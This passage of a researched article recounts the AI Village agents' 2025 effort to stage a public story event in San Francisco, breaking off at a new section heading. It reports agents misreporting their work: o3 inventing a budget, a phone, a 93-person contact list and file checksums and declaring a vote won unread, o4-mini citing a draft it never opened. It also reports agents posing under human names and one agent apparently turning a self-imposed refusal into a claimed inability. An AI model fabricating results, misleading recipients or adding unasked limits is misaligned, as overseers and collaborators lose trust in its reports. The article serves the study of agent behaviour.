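# The AI Village agents who organized a public event in San Francisco

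## The AI Village in spring 2025 and the records it left

On the evening of 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park, San Francisco, to hear *Resonance*, a science-fiction story written by a small group of AI agents. The agents had advertised the event with a target of 100 attendees and used Twitter to find a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, who read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes wherever the plot branched.

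An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, run in a loop so it can operate a computer, send messages and keep notes while pursuing a goal. The four agents running that evening were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They made up the AI Village, a public experiment that began on 2 April 2025 and has continued since.

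### Who runs it and why

AI Digest, a non-profit project that publishes demonstrations and explainers of current AI, runs the Village. The project's founder, Adam Binksmith, explained the Village's purpose in *The AI Village*, a July 2025 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that many people who do not follow the field are surprised by what existing systems can already do, and he thinks that seeing it for themselves also gives them a better idea of what to expect over the next year or two. The original idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. *Season 1 Recap*, by AI Digest's Shoshannah Tekofsky, describes his proposal as 100 agents, each with its own computer and goal, all streamed to the public. AI Digest started with four agents and one shared goal.

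The format is also a reaction to benchmarks, the fixed sets of automatically marked tasks by which researchers usually measure AI. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky argues that a benchmark, which can show whether a model solves a coding problem, cannot show what the model does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity". She calls the Village's results existence proofs, meaning that they show something can happen but not how often it would happen if the task were repeated. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) place the Village in a wider class of exercises in which researchers give an agent a long, messy real-world task and read its logs closely instead of computing a score.

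### One turn of the loop

An agent in the Village acts one small step at a time. Binksmith describes the cycle in *How the AI Village works*, a set of answers from June 2026, and his description broadly matches what he said in 2025.

1. The scaffold, meaning the program around the model, sends the model a prompt. The prompt contains a description of the situation and the available tools, which the operators (the AI Digest staff who run the Village) wrote. It also contains the agent's own memory and the latest events: chat messages, the agent's recent actions and its reasoning at the time.
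2. The model replies by choosing one tool and filling in the details, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates, a piece of text to type, or a message for the group chat.
3. The server carries out the action on the agent's Linux computer and takes a screenshot.
4. The screenshot goes into a new prompt, and the model chooses again.

An agent therefore needs many turns to send one email: it opens Gmail, clicks "compose", clicks the recipient field, types, clicks the next field, and so on. Each turn depends on the model reading a screenshot correctly, and the models of early 2025 did this badly. During the Village's first goal, several agents repeatedly typed the subject of an email into the address field, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a page of the project's online timeline. Models from companies other than Anthropic often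 missed buttons, so the scaffold gave them an extra function that returned the coordinates of whatever they described. The agents seldom used their command line, which would have spared them many of these clicks.

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his colleagues deliberately kept the scaffold simple because a structure that suited one model might hamper the next. It is unclear how much of the agents' fumbling came from the scaffold and how much from the models. AI Digest later ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and over four months Binksmith and his colleagues saw no major difference between the two copies. This suggests that the scaffold was not a major handicap in the later Village, but the test involved a newer model and a reworked scaffold, so it is weak evidence about June 2025.

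### Memory

Nothing carries over from one call of a language model to the next unless the scaffold puts it in the prompt. The Village's agents ran for weeks and built up far more history than a prompt could hold, so each agent wrote notes for itself that it saw again in every later session.

In mid-2025, an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session, as Binksmith recalled for The Cognitive Revolution. When the text grew too long, the same model condensed it. The model could in principle correct outdated lines as it did so, but if it was careless it could permanently lose information. The agents tried to protect some entries. When Binksmith asked them in May to stop writing Google Docs and use chat and memory instead, they saved the instruction with "do-not-prune" labels, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, another timeline page. They then began writing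 documents in LibreOffice, which they could not share with each other.

The operators stated the goal in the chat at the start, and in 2025 no standing part of the prompt repeated it, so the agents had to keep it in their memories through the following weeks. They did, but their memories preserved errors just as well. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, points out in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that a memory shortened enough times keeps its conclusion but loses the doubts that went with it. In a group the problem spreads, because one agent's invention can enter the others' memories as fact. This is how all four agents came to spend time in June 2025 on a contact list that never existed.

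In the 2026 version, the scaffold now prompts the agent about every 40 actions to write down what it wants to keep from the session, adds the new entry to the old memory and starts a new session. The prompt includes a reminder of the current goal, and a search tool lets agents query the Village's past transcripts. Descriptions of the Village from 2026 often present this as how it works, but the agents who planned the event had the earlier, cruder system.

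### What the agents had and what they lacked

Each agent had its own Linux computer with a browser, and a Google account with email, documents, slides and forms. The agents shared the group chat and could email a help desk when something broke. They ran for two hours every weekday and did nothing between sessions, so an email that arrived just after a session ended waited until the next weekday.

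The agents had no money or bank account. They also had no voice or phone, so they could not call a venue or sign up for the many websites that confirm new accounts by text message. They did not have the passwords to their own Google accounts, because the public could watch their screens and might have seen an agent type one. An agent that Google had logged out had to ask a person to log it back in. Binksmith said in the interview that the agents got things done in the physical world by asking people, who often agreed because they liked the agents.

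Viewers of the AI Village website could write freely in the same chat as the agents until AI Digest closed it to them later in 2025. In *Introducing the AI Village*, the launch post of April 2025, Binksmith describes the models as running autonomously but with "regular input from humans in chat". Some viewers explained how to get past a broken form. Others asked for games or tried to talk the agents out of their instructions. The chat did not distinguish the operators' messages from those of viewers, so an agent had to remember which names belonged to the people in charge. Claude Opus 4 kept a running note of which viewers were helpful and which it should not trust. The rule that operators must approve an agent's first message to a stranger came later.

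### The first goal

Before the event, from 2 April to early May, the agents' goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised $1,984, of which $1,481 was for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the page on the donation site JustGiving, opened a Twitter account and posted regularly. Tekofsky also records that Claude drafted thank-you emails to donors and then made up an address to send them to, and that the agents did not discover until day 35 that each of them had a separate computer.

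According to AI Digest's overview of the Village's history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one of the original four agents still running by the end of April. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had replaced the other three. In late May, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1 for a few days, and then Claude Opus 4 took its place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet so came to the event with the longest memory in the group and a Twitter account that already had followers.

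### The records and how far to trust them

Nearly everything known about the run comes from the people who staged it. The main narrative is AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, published in July 2025. It is jokey but fairly frank, and it gives more space to the agents' blunders than to their successes, which makes it more credible. Its figures are less reliable. It credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with more than 200 hours of running time, but the hours in AI Digest's own timeline add up to only 170 from the launch to 16 July. It also calls the gathering the first event that AI ever organised, which Tekofsky later qualified with "probably".

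Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* is the only long account from outside AI Digest and the best source for the evening itself. She wrote it within days of the event and quotes her correspondence with the agents at length, including the times of her own emails. She first heard of the event on 17 June, so she could not report first-hand on the weeks of planning. She was also an unusually sympathetic helper, having spent much of the year working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. She knew most of the people in the audience.

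The day-by-day story on the timeline, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, needs more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it months afterwards, and the page carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. It differs from Schiavo's account on what the audience chose at the second branch of the story. It also gives the number of pizzas from a neighbouring picnic as two, while Schiavo and the operators say three, though an audience member also wrote "two" in the chat that night. The page is most useful where it reproduces dated chat messages word for word.

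The transcript underlying these records is in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026), which covers the whole experiment since April 2025. It contains about 123,000 chat messages and more than a million single computer actions, most of them with a screenshot. Researchers can apply for access. According to the accompanying notes, models wrote the summaries without seeing inside the computer sessions, so the summaries rest on what the agents wrote in chat about their work, not on the work itself. The notes also include a warning that "Agents misreport", especially the older models, and that researchers should check what they say against the screenshots. All the agents of June 2025 now count as older models. The dataset omits the exact prompts, so it is hard to tell what instructions an agent had received from the scaffold at a given moment.

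No independent study of the run appears to exist. Kapoor and colleagues include the Village in their survey of ten open-world evaluations, but they did not re-examine the event, and Tekofsky is one of the co-authors. They note that write-ups of such experiments often come only from the experimenters, with little outside checking. Their table lists the human role in the Village as "Setup-only", which does not fit spring 2025, when viewers and operators were writing to the agents while they worked. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outsider, although the AI Village blog lists a guest post by her from February 2026. Her essay is about the Village's general habits, not this event.

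### Counting the days

The sources give the length of the run as 26, 30 or 33 days. The Village counts its days from 2 April 2025, so the goal officially started on day 45 (16 May) and the event took place on day 78 (18 June), which gives the timeline's figure of "33 days". This count includes weekends, when the agents did not run. The period contains 24 weekdays, which at two hours each make up the 48 hours that the timeline reports. The timeline labels these "agent hours", but they measure how long the Village was running. Four agents worked side by side, so their combined total is about 190 hours.

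The recap's figure is 26 days. AI Digest does not explain it, but the agents settled on the goal on day 43, during a short holiday between goals. Adding that day and the next to the 24 days gives 26. The "30 days" and 60 hours that Binksmith mentioned in his interview look like round numbers from memory.

The timeline's clock times also need converting. Its entries for the evening in the park begin at 01:05 on day 78, which only makes sense as Universal Time. That was 6:05 pm in San Francisco, a few minutes after the agents had come back online, according to Schiavo.

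## Choosing the goal and failing to find a venue, May to June 2025

### From a story to an event

The agents' first idea for a successor to the charity fundraiser was something they called the "One-Million-Reach" project, which was neither a story nor an event. They began planning it around 10 May, when the operators had left them unsupervised, according to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*. By the middle of the following week, they had chosen a different goal.

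On 12 May the operators gave the agents a holiday. o3 started a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, which lasted about twelve minutes, and then proposed that the agents take turns adding sentences to a story. According to AI Digest's timeline, they continued into the next day's session and produced more than 160 sentences about portals, "Resonance Echoes" and a system of rule called "Prismatic Governance". Some of this vocabulary later appeared in *Resonance*.

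The agents had reached sentence 154 on 13 May when Binksmith asked them in the chat to discuss their next big goal. He passed on suggestions from viewers: a website about AI safety, playing Pokémon, interactive fiction, and a physical event for 100 people, which was his favourite. The agents wanted to write an interactive story. The operators replied that this might be "a slightly underwhelming pursuit" for a team of leading models, as AI Digest's recap puts it. The agents then proposed combining the story with the 100-person event, an idea that had come from Twitter, and settled on the combination on 14 May. The next day Binksmith posted his wording of the goal and asked whether they wanted any edits.

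The agents only partly chose their own goal, although AI Digest describes this as letting them choose it. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he had also explained to the agents how he and his colleagues would choose, and that they ended up "gluing together" suggestions from fans. The agents combined the two ideas themselves, but both were on a list that people had given them, and they added the event only after an operator had criticised their first choice. The story was more plausibly their own idea, since they had already spent two sessions writing fiction that nobody had asked for.

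### Writing *Resonance*

In the interview, Binksmith said that the agents had no trouble writing the story, and called this a language model's favourite thing to do. On 14 May Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an outline and GPT-4.1 wrote long scenes with three points where the audience would choose what happened next. The agents took much longer to put the pieces together than to write them.

GPT-4.1 was still drafting a story outline on 20 May, according to the session list in AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, and two days later the remaining agents could not find a complete draft. The recap oversimplifies when it says that GPT-4.1 wrote the entire story in the chat within the first hours and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it into Google Slides.

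By then GPT-4.1 had gone. The operators replaced it with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on 22 May, and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 on 23 May. The timeline's narrative puts these changes on days 48 and 51, which would be 19 and 22 May. The dates of 22 and 23 May are almost certainly right because AI Digest's list of arrivals and departures gives them, GPT-4.1 was still working on 21 May, and o4-mini's saved memory is dated 22 May.

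o4-mini began by asking everyone for status updates. It then told the others that the master draft of *Resonance* ran to about 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all the branches. There was no master draft, and o4-mini had never opened one. "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up", Binksmith wrote in the chat, in a message that AI Digest's timeline reproduces. When he pressed it, o4-mini admitted that it had presented assumptions as facts, according to AI Digest's *o4-mini*, one of a series of profile pages about the agents. What did exist was a set of fragments in several documents. o4-mini spent part of its short stay merging them into a slide deck, and Claude Opus 4 continued the work the next day by writing text for the second branch point.

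Binksmith recalled that Claude Opus 4 made the slideshow, but o4-mini's sessions show that a deck existed before Claude Opus 4 arrived. Most likely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the outline and started the slides, GPT-4.1 wrote most of the scenes, and Claude Opus 4 filled in at least part of the middle.

The story's hero, Elian Voss, lives in a futuristic city and can wield an energy called "flux". This power makes Elian an enemy of the state, which is secretly harvesting flux from its citizens. The audience decides for Elian whether to hide the power, whether to bring a friend called Maya into the rebellion or side with the authorities, and finally whether to reset the city's energy grid or awaken everyone's sensitivity to flux. Schiavo thought the plot would be familiar to anyone who had read dystopian novels for teenagers, and noted some "classic LLM moralizing and positivity".

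She also found several dead ends, where a choice did not lead to a sensible next scene. Another audience member suggested to her that the agents would probably have avoided some of these by writing in plain text or a structured data file. This is plausible, since an agent had to check a slide deck one screenshot at a time but could have read a text file of a few thousand words all at once.

### The art that nobody used

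Gemini 2.5 Pro took on the illustrations. It tried several image generators, including one that was extremely slow and one that returned errors, before DeepAI produced some pictures of Elian. AI Digest's staff thought these were good, but Gemini never managed to share them. It tried pasting an image into the chat as base64, which encodes a file as a long string of characters, but the chat cut the string off. It then emailed one picture to all the other agents, who ignored it. The operators found the rest on Gemini's computer after the event.

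The deck instead used much cruder drawings that the agents had made from simple shapes. Claude Opus 4 made a hexagon to mark the option "CONCEAL" because Gemini's browser kept crashing, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*. A viewer also proposed a mascot, and both Claude Opus 4 and Gemini drew versions of a character called Kibo-chan, but the finished work did not include them either.

### Looking for a room without money

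The search for a venue began on 15 May, when the agents had no slides and no complete story. o3 led the search, and GPT-4.1's notes list o3 as the owner of "venue/logistics". AI Digest later counted how often each agent gave instructions to the others, and o3 did so most often among the agents who worked on the event.

o3 started with Peerspace, a website for renting rooms and studios, and found three places in the Bay Area for between $460 and $920. It also noted that the San Francisco Public Library had free rooms. Asked how the group would pay, o3 mentioned charging "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith told the agents that there was no such card and that he thought it was a hallucination, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact with no basis in anything it has seen. The agents switched to talk of crowdfunding and ticket sales.

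Binksmith recalled that the agents also mistakenly believed they had a budget of about $2,000, which the recap traces to o3. The figure may have come from the $1,984 they had just raised for charity. With this budget in mind, they looked at expensive venues, ranked them in spreadsheets and checked them for wheelchair access and audiovisual equipment. Viewers had to remind them that they had no money to spend.

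On 16 May o3 went through the city parks department's website and found the County Fair Building, which seats 280 but requires an application 30 days ahead. Over the next week or so the agents contacted the San Francisco Public Library, the Mission Recreation Center, the Ohana Floor of Salesforce Tower and InCommon, a LinkedIn space. These venues required a permit or 501(c)(3) status (the US tax status for charities), or could not fit the agents' schedule, but the timeline does not show which obstacle applied to which venue.

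The Melody, another San Francisco venue, quoted between $7,500 and $15,500. It is probably the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with by email before learning the price was $7,500, nearly four times even the invented budget.

After that the agents looked for free rooms, and Claude Opus 4 proposed the public library in Oakland, across the bay. The library had a suitable room but closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, and the agents were then planning a Saturday event at 7 pm. It also did not answer their emails.

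Despite all this activity, the agents sent very few emails to venues. By the recap's count, o3 sent one in the whole run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four, a total of eight in about five weeks. The count may leave out applications through web forms, since the agents reportedly contacted more places than eight emails would easily cover. Even so, they clearly spent much of their time on other things. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes "comprehensive comparison documents" about venues, and Binksmith said that the agents had real trouble with basic computer use when sending the emails.

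Binksmith also said that no real venue replied, although The Melody's quote suggests that at least one did. A viewer suggested that venues weren't replying because an email signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looks like spam. The agents then chose human names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became Claude Sinclair, and o3 became Olivia Zhao, apparently because the initials resemble "o3". The other agents began to call o3 Olivia in the chat. It is unclear whether any venue received an email from Olivia Zhao, but one that did would have had no reason to suspect that a language model had written it.

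AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge. The two Claudes sent seven of the eight emails and made up far less, which gives this view some support. But they did not secure a room either, and most of the obstacles had little to do with who was leading. Any group with no money, no charity status and a few weeks' notice would struggle to find a free indoor space for 100 people in San Francisco. A human organiser, though, would probably have discovered this in an afternoon of emails and phone calls and changed the plan.

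### The phone call

As the planned date approached and the Oakland library still had not replied, Claude Opus 4 concluded that someone would have to call. The agents had no voice or phone, so they could not do this themselves. In principle, they could have combined an internet telephone service with text-to-speech and speech-to-text programs, but that would have been a hard project in itself, and they did not attempt all of it.

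Claude Opus 4 recognised that it could not make the call. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the operators and asked them to make it. o3 insisted that it had the matter covered, and for weeks it presented itself as the team's caller. When Schiavo dealt with the agents in mid-June, o3 repeatedly offered to call her, and once told her that it had a cell phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao.

Binksmith had a tentative explanation for o3's inventions. In ordinary use, o3 tends to answer in dense professional jargon and is often right. In the Village, it could not check a fact without starting a computer session, so it may have produced whatever sounded like the update a competent professional would give. He also wondered whether o3's memory was compounding the problem, since its hallucinations seemed to become more frequent over time. He did not test either idea. The other agents tended to believe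 what o3 told them, and this effect is better documented than the cause.

About ten minutes after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email, a viewer in the chat offered to call the library for the agents. While they were working out what the viewer should say, the viewer pointed out that they could book the room online without a call or an email. None of the agents appears to have noticed this. They did start booking online, but there is no sign that they completed a reservation, and the room closed too early on Saturdays for a 7 pm event anyway.

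### Which accounts the agents could open

The agents still wanted a way to call other venues and could not count on another volunteer, so they tried to open accounts with every service that seemed relevant: Zoom, and three services that provide phone numbers or phone calls over the internet (TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio). Gemini was still trying to get into TextNow after the venue search had ended and calls were no longer needed.

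The agents had opened their own accounts on Twitter, Canva (a design site) and Etherpad (a shared text editor), but other sites required a phone number or proof of identity. o3 drafted an invitation on Partiful, a website for party invitations, but got stuck when the site required a verification code sent by text message. Several agents also spent sessions on Instagram between 20 and 22 May, installing new browsers to test the sign-up page.

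CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, were another obstacle. According to the recap, the Claude models tended to hesitate before ticking a box declaring that they were "not a robot". Most of the agents also failed the version that asks users to pick out every picture containing an object such as a bus or a traffic light. AI Digest connects these failures to the crude drawings in the slide deck, as both suggest that the agents understood images poorly. Viewers sometimes coached them through the tests.

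The agents may have imposed some of the limits on themselves. Claude Opus 4's memory from September 2025 lists as a key limitation that it "cannot create social media accounts" because of an "internal restriction". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had opened a Twitter account in the same Village months earlier, so the experiment did not forbid this in general. Claude Opus 4 may have declined to open an account at some point and then recorded its reluctance as an inability.

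### The instruction to use a park

After nearly four weeks the agents had no venue, and Binksmith sent them a steering message, which is an operator's message that changes what the agents do or corrects what they believe. He told them to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park without getting a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come.

That is the timeline's paraphrase. In the recap, the operators "ended up asking" the agents to drop the search and pick a park. In the interview, Binksmith put it more mildly still, saying he "just suggested" a park because the agents had been looping on the task for so long. None of these accounts quotes the message, but the exact words should be in the chat log, which anyone can view on the Village website, according to AI Digest's dataset notes. The paraphrases do not show how much room the message left for disagreement. However, the agents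 had been searching since 15 May and gave up almost as soon as Binksmith wrote, which suggests that they took it as an instruction.

The date of the message is more certain. The timeline puts it on day 70, which was 10 June. The timeline's narrative is unreliable about dates, as the roster changes show, but the recap independently supports this one. In the recap, the operators step in "by day 20" of a 26-day run, and the twentieth weekday after the agents settled on their goal, counting 14 May as the first, is also 10 June. Binksmith's recollection that the agents spent around 14 days on venues is somewhat low, since there were 18 weekdays from 15 May to the day before the message.

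The advice about permits mattered as well as the advice about parks, because a permit application could easily have stalled two weeks earlier, as one did later in June. The agents were trying to book Dolores Park for a second gathering on the 29th, and this time they did apply for a permit. They asked the help desk for a password to the booking system, got no answer for more than 24 hours, according to AI Digest's timeline, and then turned to other projects.

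o3 responded to Binksmith's message by choosing Dolores Park, and the agents set the event for 18 June, eight days away.

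## The contact list that never existed

Once the agents had a park and a date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began tweeting about the event. o3 then brought up a mailing list of 93 people and what it called its "personal alumni slack", a chat group for former classmates, neither of which existed. o3 had already invented a budget and a phone, but the list took up more of the group's time. Tekofsky estimates that every agent spent more than eight hours on it, about a sixth of the 48 hours that the Village ran for this goal.

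### From a remark to a file

According to AI Digest's recap, o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Claude took this as an instruction to create it and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent that found this file later could have concluded that its data had been lost, because the name and number were right but the file was empty. AI Digest does not record whether any agent reasoned this way, but all four tried to recover the list.

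The recap doesn't explain why o3 invented the list. Tekofsky's November 2025 post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a habit that may explain it. When o3 lacked a piece of information, it tended to write down a plausible placeholder and later forget that the placeholder was made up. When AI Digest gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. In another test, agents with fresh memories had to build a personal website, and o3 made up a person called Alex Doe as the subject. These tests suggest that o3 could start inventing things without a long, muddled memory, although if its memory dropped the word "placeholder", o3 would take the invention for fact. Tekofsky writes that none of the other agents had this habit, but she gives no counts.

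The agents searched Google Drive for hours. During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 checksums for files that were not there, according to AI Digest's timeline. Such a checksum is a string of 64 characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, so quoting one implies having the file. The timeline does not reproduce the checksums, but the chat log could show whether o3 ran the program on an empty file or made them up, because every empty file has the same checksum.

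Binksmith mentioned one hypothesis about this kind of behaviour to The Cognitive Revolution, though he did not put much weight on it. Models learn from text in which a remark such as "I'm checking the data" usually comes just before a more accurate answer, so they may learn to produce the remark without doing the checking.

Eventually Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the nonexistent list by collecting addresses from its own mailbox, but these belonged to the agents and the help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and added the contact addresses of three venues, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets. Apparently none of the addresses belonged to anyone who had asked to come.

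AI Digest's accounts differ on when this happened. The timeline introduces the list on day 63 (3 June), a week before the agents chose a park, while the recap places it after that choice. The recap's order fits better because a four-day search starting on 10 June would have ended on Friday 13 June, when Binksmith told the agents that they had imagined the list. o3 may still have mentioned the list earlier. If the recap is right, the search took up four of the six sessions left before the day of the event.

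### How the agents came to believe it

When o3 mentioned the list, the other agents could write in their memories that the group had a 93-person contact list, without noting that only o3 had claimed this. Binksmith said o3 could "poison the well" this way. Once recorded, the claim appeared in every prompt, next to notes about things the agent really had done.

The next time somebody mentioned the list, it matched each agent's own notes. Four agents now seemed to know about it independently, though all of them had the claim from o3. Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents went along with each other instead of checking. AI Digest's profile page *o3* later reported that, over o3's whole time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests it made of them and carried out 71%. These figures cover requests, not factual claims, so they are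 only indirect evidence about belief.

Kozobarich has observed the same thing across the Village's history. When several agents settle on one interpretation, they start to treat their agreement as evidence for it. She also describes a more controlled experiment named after the "Mandela effect", the phenomenon of many people sharing the same false memory. The researchers placed agents in group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents being tested later reported some of the false claims as their own memories.

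It is harder to explain why the agents still believed in the list after days of fruitless searching. Part of the reason may be that files in the Village really did go missing. Pieces of *Resonance* had been scattered over several documents, agents lost access to their accounts, and o3 kept posting links with the end cut off, which led to error pages. It was therefore plausible that the list existed but could not be opened, and each failed search was as consistent with that as with there being no list. Each search could also leave another note about the list in an agent's memory.

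The agents made this mistake with software too. When they documented supposed bugs in early September, they could not reproduce 48% of them, according to AI Digest's overview of the Village. Later that month, in a group exercise on recurring problems, o3 said it tended to "over-diagnose 'external bugs'" instead of asking whether its approach was wrong. It asked its teammates to nudge it by checking whether anyone else could reproduce the problem.

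Another of o3's inventions lasted much less time. Around the end of the event project, the agents held a public vote on whether o3 should remain their leader, and o3 announced that it had won without looking at the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, as Tekofsky reports. Opening the responses was enough to disprove o3's claim, but there was no contact list to open.

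The other agents ignored the real illustration that Gemini had emailed them, and Gemini itself seems to have forgotten its pictures. AI Digest could not explain why the agents remembered the contact list but not the illustration. One possible reason is that o3 had attached a task to the list, while Gemini's email does not seem to have given anyone anything to do.

### Why the corrections failed

Several viewers repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. No source examines why, though the way the Village worked suggests some reasons.

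Some viewers had tried to mislead the agents before, and a viewer's denial contradicted the notes of four agents who agreed with each other. The denial was also a chat message, which would drop out of view unless an agent saved it, while the false claim was already in memory.

Saving a correction might not have been enough either, because an agent also had to find the old false line and rewrite it. In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 received a rejection from Heifer International, a charity the agents had offered a web tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received one too, but told the group that the charity had "validated" the tool. Tekofsky found both the rejection and the claim of validation in Opus 4.1's memory. Opus 4.1 had not noticed the contradiction and went on to write in emails that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

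On day 73 Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong to think that their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. He believed that one of them had hallucinated this and that "you all recorded it to your memory". His message, which AI Digest's timeline reproduces, does not mention a mailing list or the number 93. The timeline prints it with the entry about the list, so the agents had probably come to believe that the 93 names were sign-ups. If so, the story had changed, because o3 had not called them sign-ups in its first remark.

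Unlike the viewers' comments, Binksmith's message explained how the false memory had arisen, which gave the agents a reason to distrust their own notes. It also came from someone they had learned to recognise as being in charge. After four days, the agents accepted that the list had never existed. The dates suggest that Binksmith's denial convinced them, though the recap does not credit it.

An operator's word does not always convince agents that something never existed. Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents invented a document, searched for it for a day and took people's denials as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own searches and arguments as evidence that the document existed. She does not name the document. It may have been the contact list, but a one-day search does not match AI Digest's account. A later agent wrote a history of the Village that described the episode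 as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

### The draft that o4-mini had not opened

Three weeks before Binksmith's denial, o4-mini had given the group a word count for a master draft of *Resonance* that did not exist. This claim could have spread as the one about the contact list did, since the other agents also wanted a finished draft and had trouble finding files. Binksmith challenged it within minutes, and in the same message told o4-mini that a newcomer did not need to know all the answers and that making things up would confuse the viewers and the other agents.

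o4-mini first promised to double-check the link and word count with o3 and the rest of the team, according to AI Digest's profile of it. This would have meant verifying one agent's invention by asking others who had never seen the draft either. Under further questioning, it conceded that it had no filename, but added that the draft might exist "under some other title or in a personal Drive". Even the retraction kept open the possibility of a lost file.

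The consequences were smaller than those of the contact list. Binksmith confronted the agent that made the claim, in front of the others, before they had done any work based on it. The search also turned up real fragments of the story to work with, and o4-mini left the Village the next day, taking its memory with it. The contact list had days to become established in four agents' memories before an operator denied that the list existed.

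### Looking for intent

Binksmith said in the interview that it was often hard to tell whether a false statement was an honest mistake by the model or something closer to a lie. In November 2025, after AI Digest had run 16 models, Tekofsky wrote that it had not noticed a "smoking gun", by which she meant an agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied.

AI Digest then searched more systematically, reviewing about 109,000 summaries of the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that in 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, an agent had expressed an intent to fabricate information and then done so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. Either ordinary observation had missed these cases or some of them happened after the November post.

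The figure of 64 is not a count of falsehoods, or even of lies, because AI Digest worked from summaries, which can leave out relevant sentences, and a model can fabricate something without first writing that it will. Tekofsky does not describe how AI Digest screened the summaries or checked the cases it found. She also does not break the cases down by agent, so the figure does not show whether o3 knew it was inventing the contact list. In November she had written that AI Digest had not caught o3 stating an intent to lie, although o3's falsehoods were often convenient for it.

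Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, such as testimonials from nonexistent teachers, but Tekofsky found no stated intent to deceive in the agents' reasoning.

AI Digest removed o3 at the end of November 2025, more than five months after the search for the list. Tekofsky says it was removed because it had repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. In the profile of o3 on AI Digest's website, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calls it the team's "essential infrastructure backbone" and does not mention the list.

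### Newer models and single agents

Tekofsky reports that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of the spring and stayed on task longer. In her clearest comparison, OpenAI's o3 invented resources and abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets, while the company's GPT-5.2 had done neither. But GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for far less time than o3, and AI Digest ran only one copy of each model, with one memory. The Claude agents' emails also date from late 2025, so the improvement was uneven.

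Agents also still reported work that others could not confirm. In a passage in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an agent looked for a reader's comment that Claude Opus 4.5 had reported answering. The agent found no sign of the comment on any of its own posts and called this the fourth "false completion" of the day. This agent doubted the report when its search failed, whereas the agents in June had kept looking. Doubting the report was an improvement only if the comment really did not exist.

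In February 2026 the whole Village believed that only administrators could publish websites from its account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. After Binksmith corrected this, Claude Opus 4.6 published the site at once, then spent several hours fixing the error throughout the agents' shared handbook, according to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a news page written by one of the agents. As far as AI Digest's accounts show, nobody had corrected the written copies of a false belief so thoroughly in 2025.

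Other cases from 2026 were less encouraging. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a personal blog post by floomf2653, describes how GLM-5.2 labelled a series of messages a "pressure campaign". The label entered the other agents' memories, and the next day Claude Opus 4.5 was confused because its own earlier messages did not fit the label. Kozobarich describes a sabotage game in which the agents voted out a colleague after a technical failure. An operator confirmed that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

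AI Digest ran a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and Tekofsky writes that single agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. She does not name the goals, give scores, or mention a solo attempt at the event. Her remark fits what happened in June, when three agents each lost more than eight hours to a contact list that a fourth agent had made up.

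Working together sometimes helped the agents. In a later computer game competition, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When AI Digest repeated the exercise without the shared chat, each agent stayed with the first game it had found. For the contact list, the effect of working alone would probably have depended mostly on the agent. A lone Claude would never have heard of the 93 people, but o3 working alone could still have invented them, forgotten that it had done so, and searched for them.

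## Finding a host and an audience, and the evening of 18 June 2025

### Sign-ups and publicity

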